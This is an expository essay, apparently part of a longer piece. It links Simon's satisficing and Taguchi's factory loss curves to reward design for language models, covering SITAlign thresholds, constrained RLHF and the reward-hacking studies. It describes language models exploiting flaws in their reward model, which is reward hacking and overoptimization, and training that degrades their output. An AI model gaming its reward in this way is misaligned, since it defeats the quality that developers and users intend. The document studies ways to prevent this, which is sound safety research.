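The minimum that counts as satisfactory, which Simon calls the aspiration level, can change. It tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so a person who starts out asking for too much will eventually find something acceptable. (Some AI researchers now design planning methods around aspiration levels.)

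The word "satisfice" appeared the next year in a sequel, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", where Simon wrote that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but don't generally optimize. His autobiography, *Models of My Life*, describes the 1956 paper as a formal model of how an organism could meet many needs at a satisfactory level and survive, built around the metaphor of a maze. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. A simple rule can work well in one environment and badly in another. An animal that eats the first food it finds will do fine where food is common and safe, but not where half of it is poisonous.

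Simon anticipates an objection. Suppose someone selling a house regards anything over $15,000 as satisfactory. The model then rates offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally good, although any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon gives two answers, neither of which claims that the seller is indifferent. First, offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller only has to decide whether to accept the current one. Second, rating offers as just satisfactory or unsatisfactory may approximate the seller's real preferences well enough, if extra money quickly becomes less valuable above some price.

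An appendix to Simon's 1955 paper develops the answer about sequences by showing that a seller who wants the highest expected price, and knows how likely each offer is, should still set a minimum every day. The best minimum equals the price the seller can expect by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day for three days, every price from $10,000 to $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller has to sell by the third day. On day three the seller must take the offer that arrives, which averages $15,000, so on day two the seller should accept anything above $15,000. Following that rule from day two brings in $16,250 on average, so on day one the seller should accept only an offer above that. Like the factory with its rule for replacing parts, the seller uses a limit to decide but always prefers more money.

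Few sellers know the probabilities. Simon expects a real seller to set a high minimum at first, then adjust it in light of the offers until one is acceptable. He says that people generally don't know the cost of further search either, so they can't work out how long to keep looking.

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, distinguishes satisficing from having moderate desires. Satisficing is a way of deciding when to stop looking. A person choosing a meal in a cafeteria satisfices by taking the first one that is nutritious and tasty enough. A person who wants to be a millionaire by thirty can also satisfice, by accepting the first plan that would achieve this, even though the goal is not moderate. And someone with modest wants may search hard for the best way to meet them. A tolerance band on an outcome resembles moderation, since it limits how much is required to meet the objective.

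An optimizer can also stop early, when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by the expected gain, is worth less than the time and effort of looking. But to apply this rule, the optimizer has to estimate all three, while a satisficer only has to know what is good enough. Schmidtz thinks satisficing makes most sense when a person knows what they want, cares little about the gap between adequate and best, or has other goals that need the time. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told him about listing the features he wanted in a house and deciding to buy the first one with at least 85% of them. The first house Rosenberg saw scored 85%, and he bought it.

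These reasons depend on options being hard to find or compare. Schmidtz admits that when someone already has a clearly ranked list of options, it is hard to see the point of taking anything but the best. Simon's theory therefore strongly supports stopping a search at a threshold, but it gives much less support to an objective that treats all options past the threshold as equal.

### Thresholds for a language model

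*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to language models. It presents SITAlign, a method that makes a model's answers as good as possible in one respect, such as helpfulness, while holding others, such as harmlessness, to a minimum. SITAlign works at inference time, meaning while the model is writing, so users can change the minimums without retraining it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) considers similar minimums in training, where developers subtract each threshold from the corresponding reward so that zero marks the least they will accept. (This differs from a reward ceiling, which caps how much a model can gain from a high score.)

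A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Let s be the text so far and z a possible next token. Qᵢ(s, z) is the score that the finished answer can expect from reward model i if the next token is z. SITAlign looks for new token probabilities π that

maximize E[Q₁(s, z)] − β × KL divergence from the original model,

subject to E[Qᵢ(s, z)] ≥ bᵢ for every other reward i.

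E is the average over the tokens the model might choose, and bᵢ is the threshold for reward i. Q₁ is the main objective, here helpfulness, and has no threshold. The model chooses by helpfulness among the answers that meet the safety minimum, whereas in the chemical plant, safety was the basis for choosing among the options within the yield band.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a multiplier λᵢ, which works as a weight on that reward. The best probabilities are then proportional to

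(original probability of z) × exp[(Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + … + λ_N Q_N)/β].

If the model meets a reward's threshold with room to spare, the multiplier on that reward is zero and the reward has no influence. Otherwise the multiplier is just large enough for the model to reach the threshold.

Suppose the original model finds two tokens equally likely, and β is 1. Token A leads on average to a helpfulness score of 2 and a harmlessness score of −16, and token B to scores of 1 and −8. Without a threshold, the model would choose A 73% of the time, for an average harmlessness score of about −13.8. With a threshold of −12, the right multiplier on the harmlessness score is 1/8. Both tokens then have a combined score of 0, the model chooses each half the time, and the average harmlessness score is exactly −12. With a threshold of −14, the multiplier would be 0, and harmlessness would not affect the model's choice.

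Finding the exact multipliers normally takes many rounds of adjustment, which would be too slow to repeat for every token. SITAlign instead approximates the function that determines them with a quadratic, based on the function's slope and curvature when all the multipliers are zero. It solves the quadratic in one step and sets any negative multiplier to zero. The approximation is best near zero, so it may be poor when a constraint needs a large multiplier, and the model can then miss that constraint's threshold. SITAlign also has to estimate the Q values, which it does by using an existing model to complete the answer from each of ten candidate tokens and scoring the results.

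The researchers compared SITAlign with MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted combination of the rewards. GPT-4 judged each method's answers against a baseline model's, and the win-tie rate is how often the method won or tied. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts for testing safety, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness exceeded MOD's by 22.3%. When the minimum applied to humor instead, the margin for helpfulness was about 10%. SITAlign also did better in a third test, on summaries that had to be faithful to the original text.

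However, MOD scored higher on the rewards that had thresholds. Its answers were more harmless than SITAlign's on the safety prompts, so SITAlign gained helpfulness partly by giving up harmlessness. Different weights might have moved MOD toward the same compromise, since SITAlign also chooses tokens by a weighted sum. SITAlign's advantage is that it can adjust the weights at every token to meet a stated threshold, while MOD's user has to guess which weights will meet it.

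The thresholds in these comparisons were also fairly low. The researchers set each one to correspond to a win-tie rate of 50% on the constrained reward. GPT-4 could therefore rate half of the method's answers to the safety prompts as less harmless than the baseline model's, and the method would still meet the threshold.

### What the harmlessness experiment supports

Whether SITAlign's trade-off is a good one depends on whether people have little use for more of a quality once there is enough of it, as the method assumes. The researchers tested this assumption by generating answers to the safety prompts with a small language model, Zephyr-7B-β, and scoring their harmlessness with a reward model. They divided the range of scores, −36 to 0, into six equal parts with the same number of answers in each, and asked GPT-4 whether each answer was harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that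 scored at least −12 to be harmless. The researchers concluded that the score doesn't need to be maximized as long as it exceeds a threshold such as −12.

But the share of harmless answers rose with the score. If it were 91% at one score above the threshold and 98% at a higher one, the higher score would mean less than a quarter as many harmful answers, and few people would be indifferent to that. The experiment makes −12 a plausible minimum, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to differences above it. That would require evidence that the harmless share levels off there, or that people have no preference between answers scoring −10 and −2. GPT-4 also judged only whether each answer was harmless, so the results don't measure how much harm an answer might do.

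A second experiment gives the premise some support. When the researchers raised the threshold, the win-tie rate for harmlessness rose slightly and then stabilized, while helpfulness fell. Beyond some point, then, a stricter requirement reduced helpfulness with almost no gain in measured harmlessness. Harmlessness may have stabilized because the answers were already harmless enough for GPT-4 to detect no difference, but it may also be that SITAlign couldn't find better answers among ten candidate tokens at a time.

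Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't ensure that every answer meets it, because the constraint applies to an average. In the example with two tokens, the model met its threshold of −12 exactly and still chose the token with an expected score of −16 half the time. A very harmless continuation can offset a harmful one in the average, but someone still receives the harmful one. A developer who wants every answer to reach −12 could score each finished answer and discard those that fall short, though by the researchers' figures, up to one in ten of the answers that passed might still be harmful.

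## What factories show about deviation inside the limits

In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), Deming wrote that all variation in a product's dimensions, hardness or colour causes loss, whether or not it makes the product defective. In each of the Sony and Ford stories, which came later, customers preferred one plant's products to another's, although both plants met their specifications almost perfectly.

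### Sony's two television plants

Phadke, an AT&T Bell Laboratories engineer who had learned Taguchi's methods from Taguchi, reports in *Quality Engineering Using Robust Design* (1989) that American customers in the late 1970s preferred televisions from Sony's Japanese plant to those from its American plant, even though both plants used the same design and tolerances. He credits the explanation to a report in the Japanese newspaper *The Asahi* of 17 April 1979, which compared the colour density of the two plants' sets.

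The limits on colour density were 5 units either side of the target. Sets from the American plant were spread about evenly across this range, with virtually none outside it. Sets from the Japanese plant followed a normal distribution centred on the target, with a standard deviation of 5/3 units, so about 0.3% fell outside the limits. Customers preferred the Japanese plant's sets even though it shipped more defective ones. Phadke attributes this to the Japanese plant making many more sets close to the target, since the picture gets steadily worse as colour density moves away from it.

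An even spread over a range of width w has variance w²/12, which is 8.33 for the American plant. The Japanese plant's variance is (5/3)², or 2.78. Both plants were centred on the target, so average quadratic loss is k times the variance, which makes it three times as high at the American plant. Phadke supposes that half of customers would find a set defective at 7 units from the target and that a repair costs $98. Then k is 98/7², or 2, and the average loss is $16.67 for an American set and $5.56 for a Japanese one.

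The ratio of three doesn't depend on the $98 or the 7 units, but it does depend on squaring the deviations. It is not a measurement of harm to customers. Other losses give other ratios for the same two distributions:

| Loss at distance d from the target | American plant | Japanese plant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance, d | 2.50 | 1.33 | 1.9 |
| Quadratic loss, d² | 8.33 | 2.78 | 3.0 |
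| Fourth power, d⁴ | 125 | 23.1 | 5.4 |
| Dead-zone penalty, d − 2 beyond 2 units | 0.90 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| Goalpost loss, 1 beyond 3 units | 0.40 | 0.07 | 5.6 |
| Goalpost loss, 1 beyond 5 units | 0 | 0.003 | 0 |

Only the last row favours the American plant, so the customers' preference is evidence against goalpost loss with Sony's actual limits, but not against tolerance bands in general. If customers noticed nothing within 2 units of the target and minded more and more beyond that, the American plant would do even worse than it does under quadratic loss. Crosby could say that Sony's requirement was too loose and should have been changed to 3 units, which is consistent with these figures.

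### How good the Sony evidence is

Daniels (1999), in *"Famous" Mythological(?) Studies*, asked an internet discussion group whether the Sony and Ford studies had really happened. Jay Warner, a consultant, replied that the Sony television story was real. He traced it to a 1985 book by Wu and Moore, which is based on Taguchi's work and cites the same issue of *The Asahi*, but he had never found the article or seen a translation. *Taguchi Analysis* cites another writer, Sullivan.

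The details vary between accounts. Warner gives limits of 9 and 14 in coded units, with a nominal value of 10, and says the American plant's loss was about 12 times the Japanese plant's. Those limits don't produce that ratio in any obvious way. If the American sets were spread evenly between the limits, and the Japanese sets were centred on 10 with the nearer limit three standard deviations away, the ratio under quadratic loss would be 39. If the Japanese sets were centred midway between the limits instead, it would be only about 1.5.

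Riemer (2002), summarizing a 1994 article by Albright and Roth in *Managing quality through the quality loss function*, reports that the better plant also had lower warranty expenses and narrower limits. Phadke mentions no warranty figures and says that both plants had the same tolerances. If the better plant did work to narrower limits, its success would support a narrower band as much as a continuous penalty.

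The plants may also have differed in ways other than colour density. Warner recalls meeting an employee of a large computer company in 1988 who had tested monitors with tubes from Sony's American plant. The monitors looked fuzzy, and the company eventually refused tubes from that plant. Warner takes this as a sign that the old problem had persisted, since a television engineer had said that "colour density" meant colour resolution. If density and resolution were separate properties, though, customers in the 1970s might have disliked the American sets because they were blurred.

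A comparison within one plant would have helped to settle this. If owners of American sets 4 units from the target complained more than owners of American sets 1 unit from it, colour density would be a much more likely cause, because all the sets came from the same factory. Phadke compares only the two plants, and doesn't say how many customers expressed a preference or how strong it was.

### Ford's transmissions

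The transmission story has a better source, because Ford's own managers told it on video. Cherry, in *Industrial Problem Solving*, a 1995 course sheet for statistics students at the University of Waterloo, quotes them at length. (In the 1999 discussion, L. H. Garlinghouse also remembered a training video from about 1985 in which David Schwinn, then a statistician and engineer at Ford, told the story.)

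Ford's plant in Batavia, Ohio, and an overseas supplier both made an automatic transmission that Ford had designed. The managers in Cherry's account don't name the supplier, but later accounts call it Mazda. Customers were happier with the supplier's transmissions, so the Batavia staff took ten from each source, ran them on a test stand, took them apart and measured them.

They paid most attention to the valve body, the unit that makes the transmission shift gears. Parts from both plants conformed very well to the blueprint. But the supplier's springs, valves, bores and surface finishes used about 27% of the tolerance, while Batavia's valves used 70%. When an inspector measured one bore on the supplier's units, all ten gave the same reading. He thought the gauge was broken and called a repairman, who found it was working.

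Cherry's sheet gives no warranty figures. *Forgotten lessons on part-to-part consistency from the 1980's*, a 1factory company blog post about Ford's video, reports that the Batavia transmission needed repair about four times as often as the supplier's. The post also treats the share of the tolerance used as six standard deviations. If so, the limits at Batavia were more than four standard deviations from the centre, and a centred, normal process would put only about 18 valves in a million outside them. If A is the loss at a limit, the average quadratic loss would be 5.4% of A for Batavia and 0.8% of A for the supplier, so Batavia's would be 6.7 times the supplier's.

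Ten transmissions from each plant can't establish that ratio with any precision. If the measurements behave like random samples from normal distributions, a 95% confidence interval for the variance ratio runs from about 1.7 to 27. The sample is good evidence that the supplier's parts varied less, as long as the ten units were typical of its production. If they came from a single run, they would resemble each other more than a year's output would.

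Warner cites another account, a 1988 textbook by Phillip Ross, which puts Mazda's standard deviation at about half of Ford's. Quadratic loss would then be about four times as high for Ford, the same as 1factory's ratio for repairs. This match does not confirm Taguchi's formula, because the two figures come from different secondary accounts and the repair rate may have had other causes. Even if both figures are right, many other loss curves could produce the same single ratio.

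The managers describe some other possible causes. Ronald Coosaia, who ran the Batavia plant, says the supplier's transmissions contained less contamination, with very few chips, burrs or nicks, and had much smoother surfaces. A metal chip in a valve body could interfere with a valve even if every diameter were exactly on target. Smoother surfaces and cleaner parts may have reduced repairs more than uniform diameters did.

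According to Ross's account, as Warner reports it, Mazda had used a more expensive grinder and recovered the cost through lower warranty claims. Batavia then learned from the comparison, improved its quality substantially, and overtook Mazda in the first quarter of 1987. This is better evidence than a comparison between two plants at one time, because Batavia's results improved when its methods did. However, Ross's account doesn't separate the effect of reducing variation from the effects of whatever else Batavia changed.

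### Uniform parts are not always on target

The Ford managers praise the supplier for making its parts alike, which is different from making them close to the middle of the tolerance. According to Coosaia, the supplier kept its bores on the high side and its valves on the low side, which left a little more room between them.

If Ford's engineers had used quadratic loss with the middle of each tolerance as the target, they would have penalized the supplier for this deliberate offset, even though the transmissions apparently worked better with it. So if quadratic loss is right for these parts, its target should be the clearance that works best, even when that isn't the clearance between a nominal bore and a nominal valve.

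Low variation made the offset possible. A process that uses 27% of the tolerance can move its centre by up to 36.5% of the tolerance's width in either direction before parts fall outside, while one that uses 70% can move by only 15%. The supplier's consistency may therefore have been valuable because it let the supplier choose a better average, even if small differences between valves did no harm.

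In Cherry's transcript, the Japanese bores were identical, but the first reading was at the gauge's low limit. Some retellings leave this out. In the version Daniels had heard, Ford's parts filled the whole tolerance and Mazda's clustered tightly around the target. Rip Stauffer, a former Ford worker who commented on Levinson's article, says the Japanese bores looked "identical and nearly perfect". Over the years, people retelling the story have moved Mazda's parts to the target, where Taguchi's loss is lowest.

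In another of Phadke's examples, being off centre did do harm. A manufacturer of telephone cable had to keep the resistance of its copper wire below an upper limit. When new technology made the wire more uniform, the manufacturer made it thinner to save copper, which moved the average resistance close to the limit. All the wire still met the limit, but the higher average resistance weakened signals across the network. Telephone users complained, and the extra equipment needed to fix the problem cost far more than the manufacturer had saved.

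Phadke doesn't name the manufacturer or give any amounts. Still, the cable story has a clearer physical mechanism than the Sony story, because a shared offset adds up along a line of wire as it does along the row of rods. Variation also fell while total loss rose, so a manager who watched only the variation would have thought the cable was improving.

### Good parts that fail together

Stauffer gives a more direct example of harm inside the limits, from his work at Ford in the 1970s. He and his colleagues ground circular parts that fitted around one component and inside another. To see what would happen if every part were as loose as the specification allowed, they built an assembly with the smallest permitted outer diameters and the largest permitted inner diameters. It sounded "like a washing machine full of bolts" and seized after about 40 seconds.

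This was an informal experiment, and the workers chose the dimensions themselves. It shows that parts can all pass inspection and still fail when assembled, but not that each part was bad, because any one of them might have run well with ordinary parts. The loss from a loose part depends on the parts it is assembled with, so a loss curve for that part alone can at best give an average over the assemblies it might end up in.

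How much that average rises near the limits depends on how often bad combinations occur. In Stauffer's assembly, a bad combination required four diameters to be loose at once. If each is in the loosest tenth of its range a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all four will be that loose in one of every 10,000 assemblies on average. The risk is higher when plants set their machines at one end of the range, as Stauffer says was common at Ford.

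Stauffer was disputing Levinson's statement that combinations of parts shouldn't cause trouble when every part is within specification. Levinson is right about designs whose engineers set the limits so that even the worst combination works. But as with the ten rods, limits that tight can be very expensive, so many designs rely on extreme parts rarely ending up in the same product. In those designs, parts closer to the target make the whole product safer. 1factory describes a similar problem with machines for making semiconductors. Technicians swap critical parts in a newly installed machine until it performs like an older one, even though all the parts are within specification.

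### Where the quadratic overstates the loss

Levinson mainly objects to the shape of Taguchi's curve. He calls the quadratic a one-size-fits-all model for cases where engineers have no probabilistic model of the characteristic they are measuring. He thinks it is too pessimistic when there is little variation and can lead companies to overspend.

Quadratic loss can justify spending on precision that customers don't value, as the 5-ohm resistor shows. Suppose a factory has reduced its standard deviation to a sixth of the distance between the target and the limit. If the output is normal and centred, about two resistors in a billion are out of specification. With a loss of $0.30 at the limit, the average quadratic loss is still 0.83 cents per resistor, or about $8,300 per million. Halving the standard deviation again would reduce that by $6,250. A manager could reasonably spend up to that much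 per million if resistors inside the limits differ in value to customers, but if they all work equally well, the factory would get almost nothing for the money.

Maghsoodloo and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that goalpost loss underestimates losses. For a centred, normal process whose limits are three standard deviations from the target, average quadratic loss is A/9 and average goalpost loss is 0.0027A, which they call an underestimate of 97.57%. (Sony's Japanese plant fits this description, while an even spread like the American plant's gives an average quadratic loss of A/3.) That percentage is correct only if the true loss is quadratic. If the true loss were zero inside the limits, the quadratic would overestimate losses about 41-fold.

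Maghsoodloo and colleagues found no articles critical of Taguchi's use of quadratic loss, although Spiring had proposed a replacement for it in 1993. The criticisms they review concern other parts of his work. Some statisticians thought his signal-to-noise ratios, which combine the mean and the spread in one number, were an inefficient way to find the best settings for a process. Others objected that his experiments needed too many runs. Neither criticism is about whether a part at 109 causes more loss than a part at 101.

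Stauffer recalls a seminar in which Donald Wheeler had the class estimate the Taguchi loss of a process that stayed well within its specifications but had moved off centre for a while. The loss came to thousands of dollars, and the class gasped. But they had calculated it from Taguchi's formula, so the exercise couldn't test whether the formula was right.

### Measuring the curve

A loss curve drawn from field data would make the dispute easier to settle. It would show how often products at each distance from the target need repair and what the repairs cost. Neither Phadke's account of Sony nor the Ford managers' account of Batavia includes such a curve. Marinković's example comes a little closer, but it has known losses at only two values inside the limits.

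A manufacturer could plot how loss varies with deviation from target by recording each product's measurement and serial number before shipping, then matching these to later repairs. Suppose 2% of products exactly on target need repair within three years, and 6% of those at the limit do. If the average repair costs the same at every deviation, quadratic loss implies a 3% repair rate halfway to the limit, because the excess over 2% should be a quarter of what it is at the limit. Loss proportional to distance implies 4%. A dead-zone penalty that starts at the halfway point or further out implies 2%.

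To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 2% from 3% at a 5% significance level, the manufacturer would need about 3,800 products at each distance. That is a modest number for a television maker, but far more than the ten transmissions from each plant that Ford took apart. The manufacturer would also have to make sure that products near the limit didn't differ in other ways. For instance, if most of them came from one worn machine, they might also have rougher surfaces.

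AI developers can often run a more controlled test. Suppose a developer is considering giving a chatbot the same reward for any answer between 90 and 110 words long. The developer can write 100-word and 109-word versions of the same answers, with content as similar as possible, and ask users which they prefer without telling them the lengths. About 800 comparisons would be enough to detect a preference of 55% to 45%. If users consistently prefer the 100-word versions, the equal reward would fail to penalize a real loss. If they don't, the developer can repeat the test at other lengths to find out where a loss begins and how quickly it grows.

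The factory cases are a good reason to test for losses inside the band, rather than to assume them and square the deviations. Without such a test, a designer who counts only the answers outside the band will never see a loss inside it. When the quantity is a reward model's score, one test before training isn't enough, because overoptimization can change how good the answers with a given score are.

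## Which objective limits overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality rises and then falls during overoptimization. They used a large reward model in place of paid human judges and treated its score, the gold score, as true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and optimized GPT-3 language models against the proxies.

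They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score closely follows

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downward later. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose its formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

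Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always reduce quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed. If quality has variance V and the error has variance W, each extra point of proxy score adds V/(V + W) points of quality on average. With equal variances that is half a point, so a higher score is still better and a cap would prevent further improvement. The case for a cap therefore depends on the observed fall in the gold score, from which Gao and colleagues conclude that something other than this simple kind of noise was involved.

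The usual KL penalty did little to prevent overoptimization. At any divergence, models trained with the penalty had about the same gold score as models trained without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. A trainer could instead limit the score being optimized.

### Three limits on a score

Suppose the original model's answers have an average proxy score, r, of 0, and the trainer believes quality peaks at a score of 5. A flat ceiling gives the reward min(r, 5). A saturating reward could use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which rises from 0 toward 1 in an S-shaped curve. A two-sided pull could use negative quadratic loss, −0.1(r − 5)². The table gives the slope of each reward, which is roughly how much the model gains from one more point of proxy score.

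| Proxy score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat ceiling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Saturating reward | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Two-sided pull | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

Only the two-sided pull moves a model at 8 back down. The flat ceiling leaves it at 8 unless another term in the objective, such as a KL penalty, lowers it. The saturating reward keeps rising above 8, but so slowly that almost any competing term would outweigh the gain.

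A bounded reward also limits how far training can move a model, whether or not the reward is ever flat. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the reward lies between 0 and B, and the objective subtracts β times the KL divergence from the original model, then the best model's divergence is at most proportional to B/β. This is because the best model multiplies the original probability of each answer by at most e^(B/β). Suppose one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model. With B = 3 and β = 1, the best model gives that answer at most about 20 times in a million. With an unbounded reward that scores the exploit at 20 and ordinary answers at 0, it would give the exploit almost every time.

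### Holding scores at their proxy points

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues made an early comparison of one-sided and two-sided limits. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches what a person said next. The other reward is 1 if the line has the same intent as the person's, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

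They used the average of six other measures of wording and variety as true quality. They picked these measures so that pushing either reward too far would lower the average, not to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show which limits work once overoptimization occurs, but not how often it occurs.

To find the proxy points, they first trained models on one reward at a time, with no KL penalty, and watched quality rise and then fall. The peak for each reward gave its separate proxy point. They then pooled the data from all these runs, fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores together, and took its highest point, which was at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These values differed from the separate peaks.

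The proxy points moved because the rewards are correlated. Training a model only on intent also changes its METEOR score, so a fall in quality at a high intent score may be partly due to the change in METEOR. In later runs, models trained to reach the joint proxy points did better than models trained to reach the separate points.

All the methods build on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

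| Method | Main aim | What happens to the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | Each must be at least its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Maximize a weighted sum of the scores | Each must be at most its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | Each must equal its proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize quadratic loss around the proxy points | The loss pulls each toward its proxy point |

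The first three methods adjust the weight on each reward during training, while SITAlign does so as a model is writing. In μ-PPO the weight lies between 0 and 1 and drops toward 0 once the score passes its threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that after the weight reaches zero, the score can keep rising as training improves the other rewards. For example, if intent has reached 0.48 but METEOR is still too low, training keeps raising METEOR, and intent may rise with it. In ξ-PPO the weight can go as low as −1, so training pushes an excessive score back down.

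The results fit this account. Both μ-PPO and ξ-PPO beat the other methods, and ξ-PPO did slightly better than μ-PPO. The intent score rose past its proxy point under μ-PPO, which the researchers suggest may explain why it did slightly worse. Both scores settled near their proxy points under ξ-PPO.

All-PPO, the method with true ceilings, kept both scores below their limits but produced worse text. Its main objective is to raise the same scores that its constraints limit, and in at least one run the weights and scores swung widely. This is a training problem and doesn't show that a ceiling is the wrong objective.

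PPO-SAT is the closest of the four to Taguchi's quadratic loss. Moskovitz and colleagues object that someone has to fix the relative weights of the two rewards in advance. The formula has another problem if trainers apply it to each reply separately. A reply's intent score is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and the proxy point is 0.48, so the squared loss is 0.27 for a match and 0.23 for a mismatch. The model therefore minimizes its intent loss by never matching. This happens because squaring penalizes spread as well as a wrong average, as in Taguchi's formula for expected loss. A trainer who wants a certain average has to apply the penalty to the average.

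A limit on an average, like SITAlign's thresholds, doesn't constrain each answer. A ceiling on each answer's reward removes the gain from exceeding it, but it can't hold the average at 0.48 when every score is 0 or 1.

The results also depended on where the thresholds were set. When they were 10% too low, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at lower quality, and when they were 10% too high, the model kept optimizing the rewards past the point where they were useful. With the right thresholds, ξ-PPO was also more robust than ordinary PPO to tripling the training time.

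*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the constrained method on a larger model, Alpaca-7B, with a gold reward model as the judge. The method kept the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score continued to change. If the proxy score is quality plus error, quality can fall by a point while error rises by a point, and the total stays the same. So even a perfect two-sided limit on a proxy score doesn't hold answer quality constant.

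### Ceilings and saturating rewards

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested limits on the reward for each answer. Reward hacking, a broader term than overoptimization, is when a model exploits flaws in its reward. Fixed ceilings such as min(r, 5) reduced reward hacking in Gemma2-2B, a small language model. The proxy score ended lower, and a judging model preferred the answers more often. Raising the KL penalty had a similar effect.

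They then compared several ways to transform the reward. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged each trained model's answers against those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below adjust for length because judges tend to favour long answers. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Reward | Formula | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | r | 0.1% |
| Clipping to a moving band | r, limited to the range from μ − s to μ + s | 0% |
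| Min-max scaling | (r − lowest)/(highest − lowest) | 67.0% |
| Centred sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−(r − reference))) | 70.8% |

In these formulas, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and "lowest" and "highest" are also running values. The reference is the score of an answer the original model gave to the same prompt, so the sigmoid starts near its steepest point. By default, each prompt has ten references and the reward is the average of ten sigmoids, but one reference worked about as well.

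Win rates near zero mean training ruined the model. When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, a model trained on the raw score wrote about "captivating cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens".

Clipping also has a ceiling, but it may have failed completely where fixed ceilings helped because its band moves. Suppose scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the ceiling is 1. If training raises the mean to 3 and the standard deviation stays the same, the ceiling rises to 4, and the model can get more reward by raising its scores again. The band limits how much one answer can stand out from recent answers, but not how far scores can rise over training. It also has a floor, so an answer ten standard deviations below the mean is penalized no more than an answer one standard deviation below it. This is an interpretation, since Fu and colleagues didn't isolate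 the cause. Repeating the training with the band frozen at its initial values would test it.

Min-max scaling also uses running values, but its reward stays between 0 and 1. If the range of scores grows from 5 points to 10, an extra point adds 0.1 to the reward instead of 0.2. The KL penalty isn't rescaled, so it gradually gains influence relative to the reward. That may be why min-max scaling did so much better than clipping. But when the researchers trained for a second pass through the data, the win rate for min-max scaling declined, while the sigmoid's stayed high.

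The comparison shows that a good saturating reward beats a bad band. It left out the fixed ceilings, so it does not settle whether a saturating reward beats a flat ceiling. Fu and colleagues also say that the sigmoid did little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main benefit was that the model stayed good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

### Why the sigmoid helped

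The sigmoid continues to reward higher scores after the score stops being reliable. A sigmoid value of 0.8 means the reward model gives the new answer an 80% chance of being preferred to the reference. Fu and colleagues found that these predictions matched the judge's preferences reasonably well up to about 0.8 and poorly beyond it. The sigmoid's slope at 0.8 is 0.16, compared with 0.25 at the start, so the model being trained still has nearly two-thirds of its original incentive to raise the score.

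The limit of e^(B/β) can't explain the result either. The maximum reward B is 1 and the weight β on the KL penalty was 0.005, so B/β is 200. The model that maximizes the objective could make an answer up to e^200 times as likely as before, and a limit that loose can't rule out a bad final model. The sigmoid must therefore have helped by changing how training proceeded.

Fu and colleagues think that much of the benefit came from more stable training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and reinforces behaviour based on how the actual rewards compare with these predictions. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions erratic. In line with this, the sigmoid made less difference under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic.

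GRPO may also cancel the effect of the sigmoid's shrinking slope, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose three answers score 0, 1 and 2 points above the reference. After the sigmoid and GRPO's rescaling, their rewards are about −1.30, 0.17 and 1.13. If the answers score 5, 6 and 7 instead, their sigmoid values are nearly equal, but the rescaled rewards are still about −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00. The model's incentive to raise its score is therefore almost as strong at high scores as at low ones. With a flat ceiling at 5, the rewards for this second group would all be equal and the incentive would vanish. So a ceiling and a saturating reward can have very different effects when the algorithm rescales rewards.

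Tests on other models gave mixed results. When Llama3.1-8B was trained with GRPO on the raw score, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52%, while with the sigmoid it ended near 62%. Qwen3-4B showed no lasting reward hacking under GRPO, and the raw score finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of 84% compared with 81% for the sigmoid.

### When a step is the best reward

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes rewards with an upper bound and diminishing returns as one way to stop a model from endlessly exploiting a single flaw. Wang and colleagues ask which reward between 0 and B would make the trained model most useful to a user, given a KL penalty. They arrive at a step function instead, which gives B to answers above a threshold and 0 to answers below it.

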